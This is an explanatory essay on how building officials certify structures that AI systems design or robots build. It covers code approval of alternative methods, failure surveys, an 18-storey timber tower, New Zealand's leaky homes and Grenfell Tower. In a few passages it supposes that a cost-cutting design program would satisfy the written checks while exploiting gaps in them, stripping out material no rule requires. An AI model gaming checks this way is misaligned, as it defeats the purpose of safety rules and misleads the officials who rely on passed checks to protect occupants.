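# Certifying Physical Artifacts Designed and Built by Automated Systems

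## What certification is and what automation changes

In building certification, a public authority decides whether a structure is safe enough to build and then to use. This applies to houses, office towers, stadium roofs and, under different officials, bridges. Nearly all of these are one-offs, so nobody tests a full-size copy to destruction first, as carmakers do with prototypes. The authority has to rely on indirect evidence, mostly from older structures that resemble the new one. Automated systems can now design, build and check structures, and some of the results are unlike anything built before.

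### Who approves a building

A building code is a set of rules for designing and constructing buildings, which a city, state or country adopts as law. Many American jurisdictions adopt the model codes of the International Code Council, a standards organisation. The building official is the public officer who applies the code and approves or refuses plans and work. Under the 2024 International Building Code, this officer is "authorized and directed" to enforce it. The essay *The Building Official and the Weight of Responsibility* explains that these words give the official the power to enforce the code and require the official to use it.

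To get approval, the owner applies for a permit and submits drawings and other construction documents. The building official's staff check these against the code before issuing the permit. Inspectors visit during construction, and critical work such as structural welding may also need special inspection by a qualified person independent of the builder. If the work departs from the code, the official orders a correction or stops the job. People can move in once the official issues an occupancy permit. Baltimore City's *Scope and Administration*, the procedural chapter of its code, covers permits, inspections and occupancy in the same order. The highway agency or railway that will own a bridge usually approves it, instead of the building official.

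A permit does not legalise a code violation that the reviewer missed, as a college textbook, LBCC's *Scope, Administration and Definitions*, points out. The reviewer also does not normally redo the engineering, relying instead on the responsible engineer, the licensed engineer who signs the design and answers for it. Samsami's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* explains that the model licensing law in the United States requires this engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and to be able to answer questions about the decisions in it.

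### What stands behind one beam

Suppose a steel beam spans 6 metres over a living room and supports a strip of floor 3 metres wide. A load is any force the beam must carry, such as its own weight or the weight of the floor, people and furniture. The beam's strength is the most load it can carry before it fails. The floor weighs 3 kilonewtons (kN) per square metre, where 1 kN is the weight of about 100 kg, and the building code adds 2 kN per square metre for people and furniture. Each metre of beam therefore carries 9 kN of permanent load and 6 kN of variable load.

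European practice multiplies the permanent load by 1.35 and the variable load by 1.5, which gives 21.15 kN per metre. The bending moment at midspan, the turning effect that bends the beam, is the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight: 21.15 × 36 / 8, or about 95 kN·m. A common grade of structural steel starts to stretch permanently at 275 newtons per square millimetre. Dividing the moment by that stress gives the required section modulus, a measure of how well the beam's shape resists bending, of about 346,000 mm³. The engineer picks the next size up from a catalogue. Without the two multipliers the moment would have been 67.5 kN·m, so the beam has about 1.4 times the strength needed to carry the assumed loads, a ratio called its safety factor.

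Confidence in this beam comes from calculation, testing, inspection and precedent. The 95 is calculated. The 275 comes from tests in which steel mills pull samples apart, and it is a characteristic value, a deliberately low estimate that nearly all specimens exceed. Inspection establishes whether the beam on site matches the drawing and has all its bolts. Precedent supplies nearly everything else. The 2 kN for people and furniture is based on long experience of what people put in rooms. Code committees chose the multipliers largely so that new designs would be about as strong as older ones that had served well. The formula assumes a straight, slender member that cannot twist sideways, and builders have learned when they can rely on that assumption. A prescriptive code goes further and prints a table of spans and sizes, based on decades of floors that stayed up, so that a builder can choose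 a beam with no calculation.

The arrangement works very well for people who live in ordinary buildings. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse) reports that structural failures killed three residents in the Netherlands over 17 years, or about one death a year for every 90 million residents. The count relies on newspaper reports, and a single large collapse would have raised it. Even so, the risk is far below the limit of one in 100,000 that Dutch practice accepts.

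### Three jobs a machine can take over

Designing, building and checking are separate jobs, and automation has reached each of them. Generative AI models learn from existing plans to produce new ones, and can now lay out structural components and set their dimensions (Wang and Liao, 2026, *Generative AI-driven architectural and structural engineering designs*). One AI-designed structure is a wind-turbine foundation. Robotic printers build concrete walls layer by layer. Software checks specifications and assesses the condition of bridges from images.

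Samsami cites a 2026 survey in which 61% of American construction firms were using AI or investing more in it, up from 44% a year before, and 20% applied it to design and preconstruction work. The law has changed little. The European Union's AI Act has a closed list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure that does not include buildings or bridges. American rules do not regulate the software, but they require the engineer to be able to answer for decisions that a program made. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* recommends that a senior engineer review any structural element an AI has designed. It also raises the question of whether such a design meets the legal requirement, common to many jurisdictions, that "competent persons" carry out design.

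How much automation changes certification depends on which job the machine takes over and how far it departs from established practice. If a program picks the living-room beam from the catalogue, the official has the same evidence as before and can repeat the calculation in a minute. If a robot builds a wall in a way no crew has used, the calculation may still apply, but experience of how such work goes wrong does not. If an AI system designs a structure unlike any existing one, the tables and multipliers may no longer apply, and the responsible engineer may be unable to explain why it has the shape it does. A machine that checks another machine's work can also miss the same errors.

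### Four ways a structure goes wrong

Safety factors exist to allow for chance variation, such as snow deeper than in any recent winter or a weak batch of steel. Building codes set the characteristic snow load at the yearly maximum that is exceeded once in fifty years on average, and safety factors add a margin on top, so sound structures survive bad winters. When more than fifty roofs failed in Germany, Austria and Poland in the winter of 2005–2006, the press treated the collapses as natural disasters. Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007) object in *Design of Safe Timber Structures* that a correctly designed and built roof should have carried well over the fifty-year load. A later study of 230 large timber structures, *Structural failure in large-span timber structures* (2018), found that heavy snow triggered some of the failures but was not their cause.

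Human error ranges from wrong assumptions to missing bolts. In 2003, four roof trusses of an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, collapsed two weeks after the hall opened, when the snow load was a quarter of that in the Finnish code. The failure began in a joint that had only 7 of its 33 steel dowels. That same winter, two trusses of a Danish cycling arena collapsed with no snow on the roof because the engineers had analysed the structure incorrectly.

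Other failures come from mechanisms that the profession does not yet understand. Wind set the Tacoma Narrows Bridge vibrating in 1940 until it collapsed. Around 1970 a series of steel box-girder bridges buckled in several countries, and the failure at Koblenz in 1971 killed thirteen workers while the last element of the cantilever was being installed. Terwel and colleagues found Dutch cases in which designers had specified a stainless steel for swimming pools before it was commonly known to be unsuitable. They classed these as force majeure. No one had fallen short of what a competent engineer would then have done, and a competent checker would have passed the design.

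A design can also meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and two concrete tram bridges in Stockholm came close to this. Engineers use the ultimate load, which is the expected load after the multipliers, to calculate how much steel a beam needs to resist shear, the tendency of one part of the beam to slide past the next. On most bridges the ultimate load is far above the everyday load, and the steel needed to carry it also keeps cracks small. Because trams are light, the everyday load on these bridges was already close to the ultimate load, so the strength calculation required too little shear steel to control cracking in normal service. Cracks appeared and the line closed in 2002, although Frühwald and colleagues think the bridges were probably not in danger of collapse.

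Nobody in Stockholm was trying to exploit the rule. A program that searches thousands of designs for the cheapest one that passes the written checks is more likely to produce a design that relies on such a gap, because removing material that no check requires is the first way it can cut costs.

### What the failure surveys found

Most recorded structural damage involves human error. Later researchers start from Matousek and Schneider's 1976 survey, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, which covers 800 cases of damage obtained from insurers. For 723 of them, Matousek and Schneider checked whether anyone in the building process had considered the influence that triggered the damage. As Frühwald and colleagues tabulate the answers, nobody had considered it in 26% of cases, someone had considered it incorrectly in another 26%, and insufficiently in 16%. Together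 these make up 68% of the cases, or three-quarters of those where the answer was known. In a further 22%, the people involved had seen the risk and accepted it.

Frühwald and colleagues also reproduce a table by an investigator named Walker, which assigns 90% of failures to gross human error and 10% to effects that a larger safety factor could have offset. The 90% is too high because it includes 7% for unforeseeable misuse, sabotage, natural catastrophe and deterioration, and 5% for "others". Gross human error therefore accounts for 78% at most.

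The breakdown is more relevant to automation than the total. Serious mistakes in calculations and drawings caused 7% of the failures. Misjudging the loads, or how the structure or its connections would behave, caused 43%. Unfavourable variation in the loads caused none. Software that makes no arithmetic errors would prevent some of the 7%, but an AI system can still make the misjudgments behind the 43%.

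Later studies report similar figures. Terwel and colleagues combined 741 Dutch cases from a trade newspaper, a confidential reporting system and arbitration awards, and attributed about 90% of failures to human error. The main cause lay in design in about 35% of cases, in construction in about 30% and in use or maintenance in about 10%. Terwel (2014), in *Structural safety*, attributes 80–85% of failures to inadequacies in the design and construction process. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, review studies whose figures range from 60% to 90%. They regard the label "human error" as part of the problem, because investigators tend to stop once they have found a person who erred and do not ask about the deadline, the unclear division of responsibility or the small budget for checking. If AI makes design cheaper and faster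 while the budget for checking stays the same, that budget becomes even less adequate.

None of these samples is random. Frühwald and colleagues warn that the parties to a failure often have reason to hide the facts, and what a survey finds depends on how cases reach it. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) collected 275 errors in North American concrete structures. About three-quarters were discovered only through the structure's behaviour, 39 of them through collapse and 172 through cracks, leaks, settlement and similar problems. By contrast, 84% of cases in the Dutch confidential system, where building control officers and structural engineers file most of the reports, involved no damage. Errors caught in plan review seldom reach a newspaper or an insurer, so surveys that rely on those sources can make plan review and inspection look less effective than they are.

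The surveys have another bias, which matters most for new kinds of structure. They count failures among buildings whose codes already allow for chance variation and for the mechanisms that earlier collapses exposed. This is partly why chance and unknown mechanisms account for so few of the recorded failures. Only about 15% of the Dutch newspaper cases involved an unusual design. The percentages therefore cannot be applied to a structure with a new form, material or construction method. Its designers have no service history from which to set the multipliers, and it may be vulnerable to a mechanism that engineers have not yet recognized, as the Tacoma bridge was to vibration.

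Engineers have usually filled such gaps after failures. When bridges fell, investigators worked out why, committees rewrote the rules, and that type of collapse became rare. A building official cannot approve a new kind of structure on the expectation that early collapses will supply the missing evidence. The official can still use calculation, testing and inspection, but all three depend on experience with similar structures to choose the loads, decide which failures to test for and recognize a bad joint. A design without precedent needs some substitute for that experience.

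## How regulators approve a technique the code does not cover

American building codes accept comparison with something the code already allows as a substitute for experience. An applicant who wants to use a material, design or method that the code does not mention must show that it is at least as good as what the code prescribes. Permission granted this way is called an alternative-method approval. The rule is in Section 104.2.3 of the 2024 International Building Code (Section 104.11 in earlier editions), and Massachusetts has the same rule in its state regulations.

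### What the applicant has to show

A technique that the code does not mention is lawful if the building official approves it, although the 2024 edition excludes anything the code specifically prohibits. The official must find that the technique complies with the intent of the code and is at least equivalent, for its purpose, to the prescribed one in certain attributes. SBCA's *Alternative materials and Research reports* reprints the 2015 list: quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety. The 2024 version, in the International Code Council's *BCAC ADM Item 7* (2023), replaces fire resistance with "fire safety".

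That change widens the comparison. Fire resistance is how long a wall or column keeps performing its function in a fire. Fire safety also includes how easily a material ignites, how fast flame spreads across it and how much heat it gives off. The first draft of the 2024 rewrite, in the International Code Council's *BCAC PC Report* (2022), listed these properties. The later text does not, so the official has to work out which of them matter.

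The applicant must prove that the technique meets the standard and pay for the evidence. The official can order tests "at no expense to the jurisdiction" and approves the test procedure where no recognised method exists. Since 2024, the tests must also be large enough in scale to predict how the technique will perform as installed, so testing a small sample is not normally enough for a whole wall. Once the official finds that the alternative meets the standard, the official must approve it.

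Most applicants submit a report instead of raw test data. An evaluation report comes from a body that the official recognises as competent to assess such products, and the official must still approve the report's use in the particular building. Any other report must describe the tests and analysis that show equivalence, and must come from an engineer, specialist or laboratory acceptable to the official. The 2024 edition also lets the official require a peer review by someone the official approves.

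An official must give written reasons for refusing a technique but not for approving one, although the application and the approval decision must be kept on file. SBCA, a trade association for makers of structural building components, argues that rejecting a licensed engineer's sealed report without detailed written reasons restrains trade. Its members gain from that reading, and the code requires only that the official state the reasons. Even so, this requirement makes refusal harder for an official who is uneasy about an unfamiliar design but cannot name the defect.

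The 2024 edition also exempts proposals from the comparison if they comply with the Council's separate performance code, which states goals and leaves the means open. The exemption does not cover structural materials or structural designs, so a novel structure must still be shown to match a benchmark.

### How Phoenix applies the rule

Phoenix, Arizona, has a written procedure for approving alternatives to its code. *Alternative Material, Design, or Method Requirements* (Proczka, 2024) defines an alternative as anything the code does not specifically prescribe, including the use of a published standard for a purpose for which the code does not cite it. An earlier version (Proczka, 2020) explains that alternatives are allowed because a code that addressed every possible kind of construction would be too long and leave no room for innovation.

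Suppose a builder in Phoenix wants to hang floor beams from a new patented steel bracket. If the bracket has a report from ICC Evaluation Service (ICC-ES), the product-evaluation arm of the International Code Council, or from a similar body, the builder cites the report on the drawings. The city's plan reviewer checks that the report covers this use, contains enough information and gives no sign that the bracket is inferior to what the code prescribes. If so, the reviewer treats the report like any standard that the code cites, and the builder needs no separate application. The reviewer can reject the report if reading it would take "an inappropriate amount of time".

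In that case, or if the bracket has no report, the builder applies to the building official. The builder can commission a report on this bracket alone, with test data from an accredited laboratory. An Arizona-licensed engineer seals the report and takes responsibility for it. If no test standard exists for such brackets, the builder asks the city for a meeting to settle what to test and how. The official can suspend or revoke the approval later if the information was wrong or the builder did not meet the conditions.

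Under the quick procedure the city relies heavily on the evaluation body, and Phoenix demands more of that body than the model code does. The first draft of the 2024 rewrite would have required evaluation bodies to take public input on their criteria and publish them. The later text requires only that a report identify its criteria and that the official be able to obtain them. Phoenix requires public comment, a public hearing, and final approval of the criteria by at least five officials who work for code-enforcement authorities. It also requires accreditation, and the 2024 revision added that accreditation alone is not enough. Proczka admits that objective guidance on which sources to trust is hard to find and that, in rare cases, reports appear to contain incorrect or incomplete information. Phoenix accepts two accreditors for evaluation bodies. One of them, the International Accreditation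 Service, belongs to the International Code Council, as does ICC-ES.

### How one approval becomes a general rule

An approval in Phoenix does not bind officials in other cities. Ellis (2018), in *Construction referees*, compares an official who must approve test procedures for an unfamiliar product to a referee who writes the rules during the game, while every other referee writes different ones. Ellis's solution is acceptance criteria, which are published lists of the tests and limits that a type of product must meet. Ellis has an interest in the system, as a member of the ICC-ES board and an employee of Simpson Strong-Tie, which sells structural connectors.

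*Assessment of Alternate Materials and Methods of Construction* (Thomas, 2017) describes how ICC-ES produces such criteria. When a manufacturer submits a product, the staff look for a fit among their existing criteria, of which there were 337 sets in 2017. If none fits, they work out with the manufacturer what equivalence means for this product, which tests would show it and what limits to place on the product's use. A committee of nine building officials then holds a public hearing and votes. An independent laboratory runs or witnesses the tests, ICC-ES engineers review the results, and ICC-ES publishes an evaluation report. At least once a year, an inspector visits the factory to confirm that the product still matches the one that passed the tests.

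The wood I-joist began as a novel product and is now covered by the building code. It is a floor beam shaped like a capital I, with a strip of solid or laminated wood along the top and bottom and a thin panel between them. The first all-wood version appeared in 1969. ICC-ES later evaluated I-joists under criteria called AC14, which refer manufacturers to a consensus standard, ASTM D5055, for the tests. The International Building Code now cites ASTM D5055 directly, so a builder who uses I-joists no longer has to ask for an alternative-method approval. Similarly, officials had to treat covered shopping malls as alternative designs until 1982. Robot-printed concrete walls are partway through the same process, with acceptance criteria called AC509 and a standard called ICC 1150.

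The last step is slow. The International Code Council revises its codes every three years, and each proposal goes through committee hearings, a public comment hearing and a final online vote by government members. For the 2027 codes, the Council introduced a "three strikes rule", under which a proposal that failed at both committee hearings and the public comment hearing did not reach the final vote. *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026), from the National Association of Home Builders, reports the results of that vote. Cities then take years to adopt a new edition. The procedure that Phoenix revised in May 2024 still referred to the 2018 edition.

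This process suits mass-produced products. A laboratory can break twenty brackets to learn about the rest because they are all nearly identical, and an inspector can check that the factory keeps making them the same way. A structure that an AI system designs for one site has no identical copies to test. An evaluation report could cover its joints or its material, but the official would still have to review the overall arrangement as a single case.

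### Routes in Germany, France and the European Union

Germany has separate permissions for one project and for general use. According to Hamburg's entry in the FIM-Portal (2024), a German government catalogue of public services, an applicant seeks consent for the specific building when the work is innovative or non-standard. The Bavarian building ministry's *Bauen in Bayern mit Zustimmung im Einzelfall* (2018) describes this consent as a way to use new developments for the first time, and includes a picture of a space frame with unusual fixings in a Munich office tower.

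DIBt, Germany's national institute for building technology, issues general approvals that are valid in every German state for a limited time. *C.B.S. Wand-, Decken- und Dachelemente* (2024) covers a system of wall, ceiling and roof panels that DIBt first approved in April 2021. DIBt replaced the approval in December 2022 and again in June 2024, with the last version running only until April 2026. *Allgemeine bauaufsichtliche Zulassung/Allgemeine Bauartgenehmigung Nr. Z-14.4-500* is revocable, and DIBt can change its terms when new technical knowledge requires it. The holder must immediately report any change to the information on which the approval is based. That duty would be useful to officials but demanding for the maker of a design program that changes with every update.

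France has an explicit procedure for approving experimental techniques, called ATEx (technical assessment of experimentation) and run by CSTB, the French building research centre. Case a covers a technique used on several sites, within limits on time and quantity. Case b covers a single identified project, and case c covers a new project that builds on an earlier case b assessment (CSTB, 2025). CSTB decides together with a committee that includes manufacturers, inspection bodies, architects and builders. Roger (2013) describes the ATEx as a quick first evaluation that lets a new product reach its first reference sites. A fuller opinion, the Avis Technique, is valid for two to seven years.

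Insurers create the pressure to obtain an ATEx. Bossa (2025), writing for a French inspection company in *Comment SOCOTEC accompagne l'innovation*, defines innovation as everything outside existing standards, trade rules and CSTB opinions, and explains that insurers will not cover such work until it has been assessed. After a favourable ATEx, the insurance contract applies without special formalities.

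In the European Union, when no harmonised European standard covers a construction product, its manufacturer can request a European Technical Assessment, which records how the product performs and allows it to carry the CE mark. Regulation (EU) 2024/3110, which succeeds the 2011 construction products regulation, keeps this route. The assessment does not set the performance a given building needs, so under a German list of accepted proofs in the FIM-Portal, a CE mark counts only if the declared performance meets the project's requirements.

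Among these arrangements, case c of the ATEx comes closest to what AI-designed structures would need. If a program produces a family of related designs, assessors could examine one in depth and then examine how later ones differ from it. The difficulty would be deciding when two designs are related, since a small change in shape can change how a structure fails.

### An 18-storey timber tower

Brock Commons Tallwood House, an 18-storey student residence with 404 beds at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, needed its own regulation because the provincial building code of the time limited timber housing to six storeys. The ground floor and two shafts for stairs and lifts are concrete. Above the ground floor, panels of cross-laminated timber, made of boards glued in crossing layers, rest on columns of glued timber.

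The university regulates building on its own land, much as a small town does, but it could not waive the provincial limit. It brought in the province's Building and Safety Standards Branch to draft a site-specific regulation, a set of rules for this one building. British Columbia (2012) had already written one for a smaller timber building, the Wood Innovation Design Centre. The new rules were meant to make the university's building at least as safe as a non-combustible building of the same size. The university had one on campus for reference, Ponderosa Commons, an 18-storey concrete residence that Canadian Wood Council's *Brock Commons Tallwood House* (2019) names as the starting point for the design.

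Two outside firms reviewed the structure, according to the University of British Columbia's *Brock Commons Tallwood House Code Compliance* (2022). A Vancouver firm examined the overall concept and the use of the codes. It asked for more work on how the floor panels bend in two directions and on the patented connections between them. A Swiss firm with experience of timber buildings checked the panels and columns and found them acceptable. Two expert panels, one for structure and one for fire, then considered the reports and the proposed rules.

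The reviews had limits. The Swiss firm used load assumptions from the project's own structural engineer, so it would not have caught a mistake in them. Misjudged loads were among the causes of many of the failures in the surveys that Frühwald and colleagues tabulated. The Vancouver firm had a seat on the structural panel that received its report.

Fire was the hardest comparison because timber, unlike concrete, burns. The budget and schedule did not allow enough fire tests to show directly that the design matched a non-combustible tower. Instead, the team covered the timber with enough layers of fire-rated gypsum board to provide two hours of fire resistance. It also added sprinklers throughout and a 20,000-litre tank that could supply them for about 30 minutes if the city supply failed. UBC News' *Shigeru Ban design attains 'Alternative Solution' building permit* (2018) reports a requirement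 that gypsum board cover all the timber. In the finished building, the only exception is the top-floor lounge, where sprinklers protect ten bare columns.

Both panels gave unanimous support in April 2015, and the minister approved British Columbia's *UBC Tall Wood Building Regulation* (2015) that September. It limits the building to 18 storeys and requires firm ground of a specified class. The ground floor must contain assembly spaces without commercial cooking equipment, and every floor above it must be residential. A separate schedule changes the building code's technical rules for this tower. The building is identified by its plot of land, so the regulation cannot apply to a second tower.

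The need for approval shaped the design. The engineers chose concrete shafts because they did not expect to get timber ones approved in time. In the University of British Columbia's *Brock Commons Tallwood House Design and Preconstruction Overview* (2017), the structural engineer explains that "everybody knows how to deal with concrete cores". The team also used standard components wherever it could and built a two-storey mock-up before construction. Andrew Harmsworth, the project's fire engineer, estimated that getting code approval took 70% of the work on the project.

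Canada's 2020 national code later introduced "encapsulated mass timber construction" for buildings of up to 12 storeys (Alam, Ibrahimli and colleagues, *Advancing Tall Wood Buildings Within Canadian Provincial Building Codes*). British Columbia adopted those provisions early, in 2019 (Canadian Consulting Engineer, *B.C. building code to allow 12-storey mass timber builds*, 2019). In April 2024 the province raised the limit to 18 storeys (Fabris, *British Columbia changing building code to allow mass timber structures*, 2024), less than nine years after a building of that height had needed its own regulation.

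### When nothing similar exists

The designers of Brock Commons kept it similar to a conventional concrete building. Its floors, columns and shafts did their usual jobs, so the reviewers could concentrate on the timber. A structure without recognisable beams or columns, such as a branching shell generated by an optimisation program, has no such conventional counterpart. The official can compare its material with a known one but has no prescribed shape to compare it with.

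Thomas teaches officials to handle such cases by identifying a rule's purpose and asking whether the alternative serves it as well. This works when the purpose implies a measurable level of safety, but often the purpose implies no such level. Thomas notes that prescriptive rules do not necessarily rest on current fire science or engineering and that many came out of consensus. An official can see why a room for more than ten people needs two exits, but the rule contains no figure for the risk that remains with two. For an unusual structure, the official would have to judge how safe the prescribed one is before deciding whether the new one is as safe.

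The prescribed technique may also have benefits that nobody wrote down. A solid timber joist keeps carrying load in a fire longer than an I-joist does, because its thick section takes longer to burn through than the I-joist's thin web. AC14 includes tests of the I-joist's strength and adhesives but leaves fire resistance optional. Thomas asks whether floors have an expected fire performance at all, and suggests half-inch gypsum board as an effective barrier. Manufacturers had matched the listed properties, but the solid joist's advantage in a fire came from extra wood that it did not need for strength. A program that removes any material that no check requires would remove that wood too.

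A list of attributes also does little to help officials identify failure mechanisms that the profession has not yet recognised. An official who had compared the design of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with earlier suspension bridges on strength, quality and durability would have had no particular reason to ask how it would move in a steady wind. "Safety" is on the list and is broad enough to cover that question, but the official would still have had to think of it.

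### Codes judge the object and not its designer

Every attribute in Section 104.2.3 is a property of the thing to be built, and none concerns who or what designed it. The section regulates only those who supply evidence. The engineer who writes a report, the laboratory that runs a test and the peer reviewer must each be acceptable to the official.

Suppose an AI system designs the steel frame of a four-storey office from catalogue sections, standard bolted joints and the code's formulas. Nothing in the frame is an alternative under Phoenix's definition, so the frame goes through only ordinary plan review. The German and French procedures would not apply either, because they also cover only techniques outside the established rules.

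There are good reasons for this neutrality. A beam carries the same load whoever chose it, and an official can examine a drawing far more easily than the process that produced it. Engineers have used design software for decades, so a rule that singled out AI would have to distinguish it from that software, which is hard to do. People can also remain accountable when their tools change. At Brock Commons, a specialist modeller built a detailed digital model and helped optimise the design, but the architects and engineers of record kept legal responsibility for the design.

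The case against neutrality between human and automated designers is that a plan reviewer checks some points and infers that the rest is sound. That inference is reasonable for a human engineer, because the skill that got the checked points right also produced the others. A cost-cutting program will get the checked points right whether or not the rest is sound, so passing the same checks is weaker evidence that its design is safe.

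Coverage by the code is also a poor measure of how unusual a structure is. Engineers normally repeat a few beam sizes across a building to keep construction simple, which leaves many of the beams stronger than they need to be. An optimised frame could give every beam its own size and load all of them close to their limits at once. Each beam would satisfy the formula in the code, but the frame as a whole would have less reserve strength than the frames on which engineers' trust in the formula is based. Meanwhile, an ordinary product can need the building official's approval because the code does not cite its standard for that use.

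Officials could close part of this gap with their powers under the rewritten Section 104. They can require the owner to supply, at no cost to the jurisdiction, a technical opinion from a qualified engineer or specialist on whether a design complies with the code, and they can order tests when the evidence is insufficient. Both powers apply even when the design is not an alternative. But officials decide whether to use them, and Section 104 does not require applicants to disclose that an AI system produced the design, so an official may have no reason to request an opinion or tests.

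## Performance-based codes and two of their failures

The comparison that Section 104.2.3 requires is hard to make when a structure has no counterpart in the code. A performance-based code removes the need for that comparison by stating what a building must achieve and letting the designer use any material or form that achieves it. England adopted rules of this kind in the 1980s, and New Zealand did so in 1993. Both countries later found dangerous or rotting outside walls on thousands of buildings, many of which had official approval.

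### From a goal to a wall

A performance-based code can have five layers. The table follows one requirement through all five, using the English rules that applied when builders re-clad Grenfell Tower in London.

| Layer | What it does | Fire spreading over an outside wall |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Gives the reason for the rule | Fire should not kill or injure people in or near the building |
| Functional requirement | Describes what part of the building must do | Walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position |
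| Measurable criterion | Sets a pass mark | Five metres above the opening where the fire burns, the temperature must not rise by more than 600°C for 30 seconds within 15 minutes of the fire taking hold |
| Method of verification | Sets the test or calculation that produces the figure | A laboratory builds the complete wall, at least 8 metres high, and burns a stack of timber in an opening at its foot |
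| Ready-made solution | Describes a wall that needs no such test | Above 18 metres, insulation that hardly burns, and an outer surface rated Class 0 in small laboratory tests |

A designer could either pass the large test or follow the ready-made solution. In England, following the solution counted in the designer's favour but did not prove compliance. New Zealand gives it more weight. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) explains that councils there must accept a building that follows an officially approved solution. A designer who does anything else must show that the building meets the code.

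A prescriptive code has only the last layer. When Parliament regulated the rebuilding of London after the Great Fire of 1666, it required outside walls of brick or stone, which an inspector could check by looking. The rule also excluded any cheaper wall that resisted fire equally well. In the 1980s, the New Zealand building industry complained that its own rules did the same. At that time, 19 government departments administered building provisions in more than 30 Acts, and councils added bylaws that differed from place to place.

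### Leaky homes in New Zealand

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced earlier building rules with a single performance-based code. In *Regulating the Building Industry*, Layton describes the aim as a more innovative and efficient building industry. The Act also ended the councils' monopoly on checking by letting owners hire private building certifiers to review plans and inspect work.

From the mid-1990s, developers built large numbers of houses and flats in a Mediterranean style, with flat plastered walls, balconies and no eaves. The plaster covered sheets of fibre cement or polystyrene on a timber frame. Builders of older New Zealand houses had assumed that some rain would get behind the cladding, and had given it a way to drain and dry. The new walls relied on a perfect seal and often had no cavity behind the cladding. Wind drove rain in through joints and around windows, where builders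 had left out flashings, the strips that direct water away from a gap. The water could not get out, and much of the timber framing was untreated. Hunn and colleagues saw frames that had rotted within two years.

The code was weak on outside moisture. Its goal was to protect people from illness and injury, and it didn't mention damage to the building. It gave no measurable criterion for whether a wall met that goal. A council or certifier only had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that an unfamiliar cladding would work. The clause on structural strength, by contrast, came with detailed solutions and criteria, and checkers concentrated on it and similar clauses.

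Without a criterion, councils and certifiers relied on documents that the applicant supplied. They often accepted product appraisals, many from the research organisation BRANZ, without further scrutiny. An appraisal covered the cladding, but most leaks occurred where one product met another. The Act did not require an inspection before the cladding closed up the wall. Some people in the industry told Hunn and colleagues that inspection fees were too low to pay for one, and some councils judged staff by how quickly they issued consents. Hunn and colleagues concluded that it had become too easy to get an unconventional cladding approved.

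Private certifiers depended on the owners who hired them, but the evidence that this explains the crisis is weak. Hunn and colleagues found little difference between how certifiers and councils performed. Both worked under pressure to be cheap and fast.

George Hawkins, the minister responsible, took comfort from the report. According to Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister*, he said that nobody had yet found a leak in a building that complied with the code. That is close to true by definition, since the code required walls to keep out damaging water. Such a requirement gives officials little help when they are deciding whether to issue a permit, because a wall can only fail it after water has come in.

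Early warnings came from Vancouver, which stopped most construction with a similar plastered cladding in January 1996, and North Carolina, which restricted it two months later. The New Zealand regulator did not tell its minister about the leaks until April 2002, and its chairman later apologised for the delay, as Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* records. Companies that built the same proven designs by the hundred generally did not have the problem, but one-off and developer-led projects did.

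The estimated cost rose sharply. Hunn and colleagues guessed in 2002 that repairs to a decade's worth of apartments would cost NZ$120–240 million, assuming $20,000 each. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes of all types had weathertightness failures. Its consensus figure was 42,000 homes and $11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $270,000 per home. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports that an expert panel had argued for the top of the range, almost $23 billion, a figure officials considered too high.

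Layton warns against reading the $11.3 billion (about $5.6 billion in 1991 prices) as the net cost of the reform. Some of the failures might have happened under the old rules, and the gains from cheaper and more varied building should be set against the cost. Layton thinks it conceivable that the country gained overall. If so, the gains went to builders and buyers across the country, while particular owners, councils and taxpayers paid for the repairs.

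Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004 and abolished the regulator. Councils now need accreditation before they can issue consents. Private bodies may apply too, but none had qualified when Layton was writing in the early 2010s. The ready-made solution for rain also became much more specific. It scores a wall for risk on features such as wind exposure, height and eaves width, and requires a drained cavity behind the cladding where the score is high. The country kept its performance-based code, as Hunn and colleagues had advised. The 2004 Act, with many amendments, still governs building there, but it has not ended the problem. BRANZ's *Weathertightness* cites several studies that found leaks in houses less than ten years old.

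### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of council flats. A refurbishment completed in 2016 wrapped it in plastic foam insulation and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. On 14 June 2017, a fire in a fourth-floor fridge reached the panels and spread quickly up the outside of the tower, killing 72 people. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024. BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* lists "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of the cladding and insulation among the report's findings.

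The second volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* examines how those companies used tests and certificates. Arconic made the panels and sold them to fabricators, who either prepared them for riveting to the wall or folded them into trays called cassettes. Arconic knew from tests in 2005 that the cassettes behaved far worse in a fire than the riveted panels, but it withheld those results from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies building products. In January 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that treated the panel's surface as equivalent to Class 0. Arconic marketed the panels with this certificate until after the fire. In April 2014 it sent a copy to Harley, the cladding contractor that installed cassettes on Grenfell Tower.

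Kingspan's K15 insulation made up a small part of the wall. In 2005 Kingspan passed the large fire test with a wall containing K15, but a pass applies only to the exact combination of materials tested. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports that Kingspan knew this and still sold K15 as suitable for high-rise buildings of every design. Kingspan obtained supporting certificates from the BBA and from LABC, an organisation that represents council building control departments.

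Celotex, a competitor, made most of the insulation on the tower. Its first test wall failed in early 2014. That May, Celotex put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards near the temperature sensors in a second wall, which passed. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, ran the test and left the boards out of its report. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found BRE complicit in what it called a dishonest scheme by Celotex.

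The BBA was not part of any such scheme. The inquiry blamed the BBA's incompetence and its habit of accommodating the manufacturers who were its customers. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which is supposed to make sure that certifiers do their work properly, relied too heavily on their candour. The local council was responsible for building control at Grenfell and also owned the tower.

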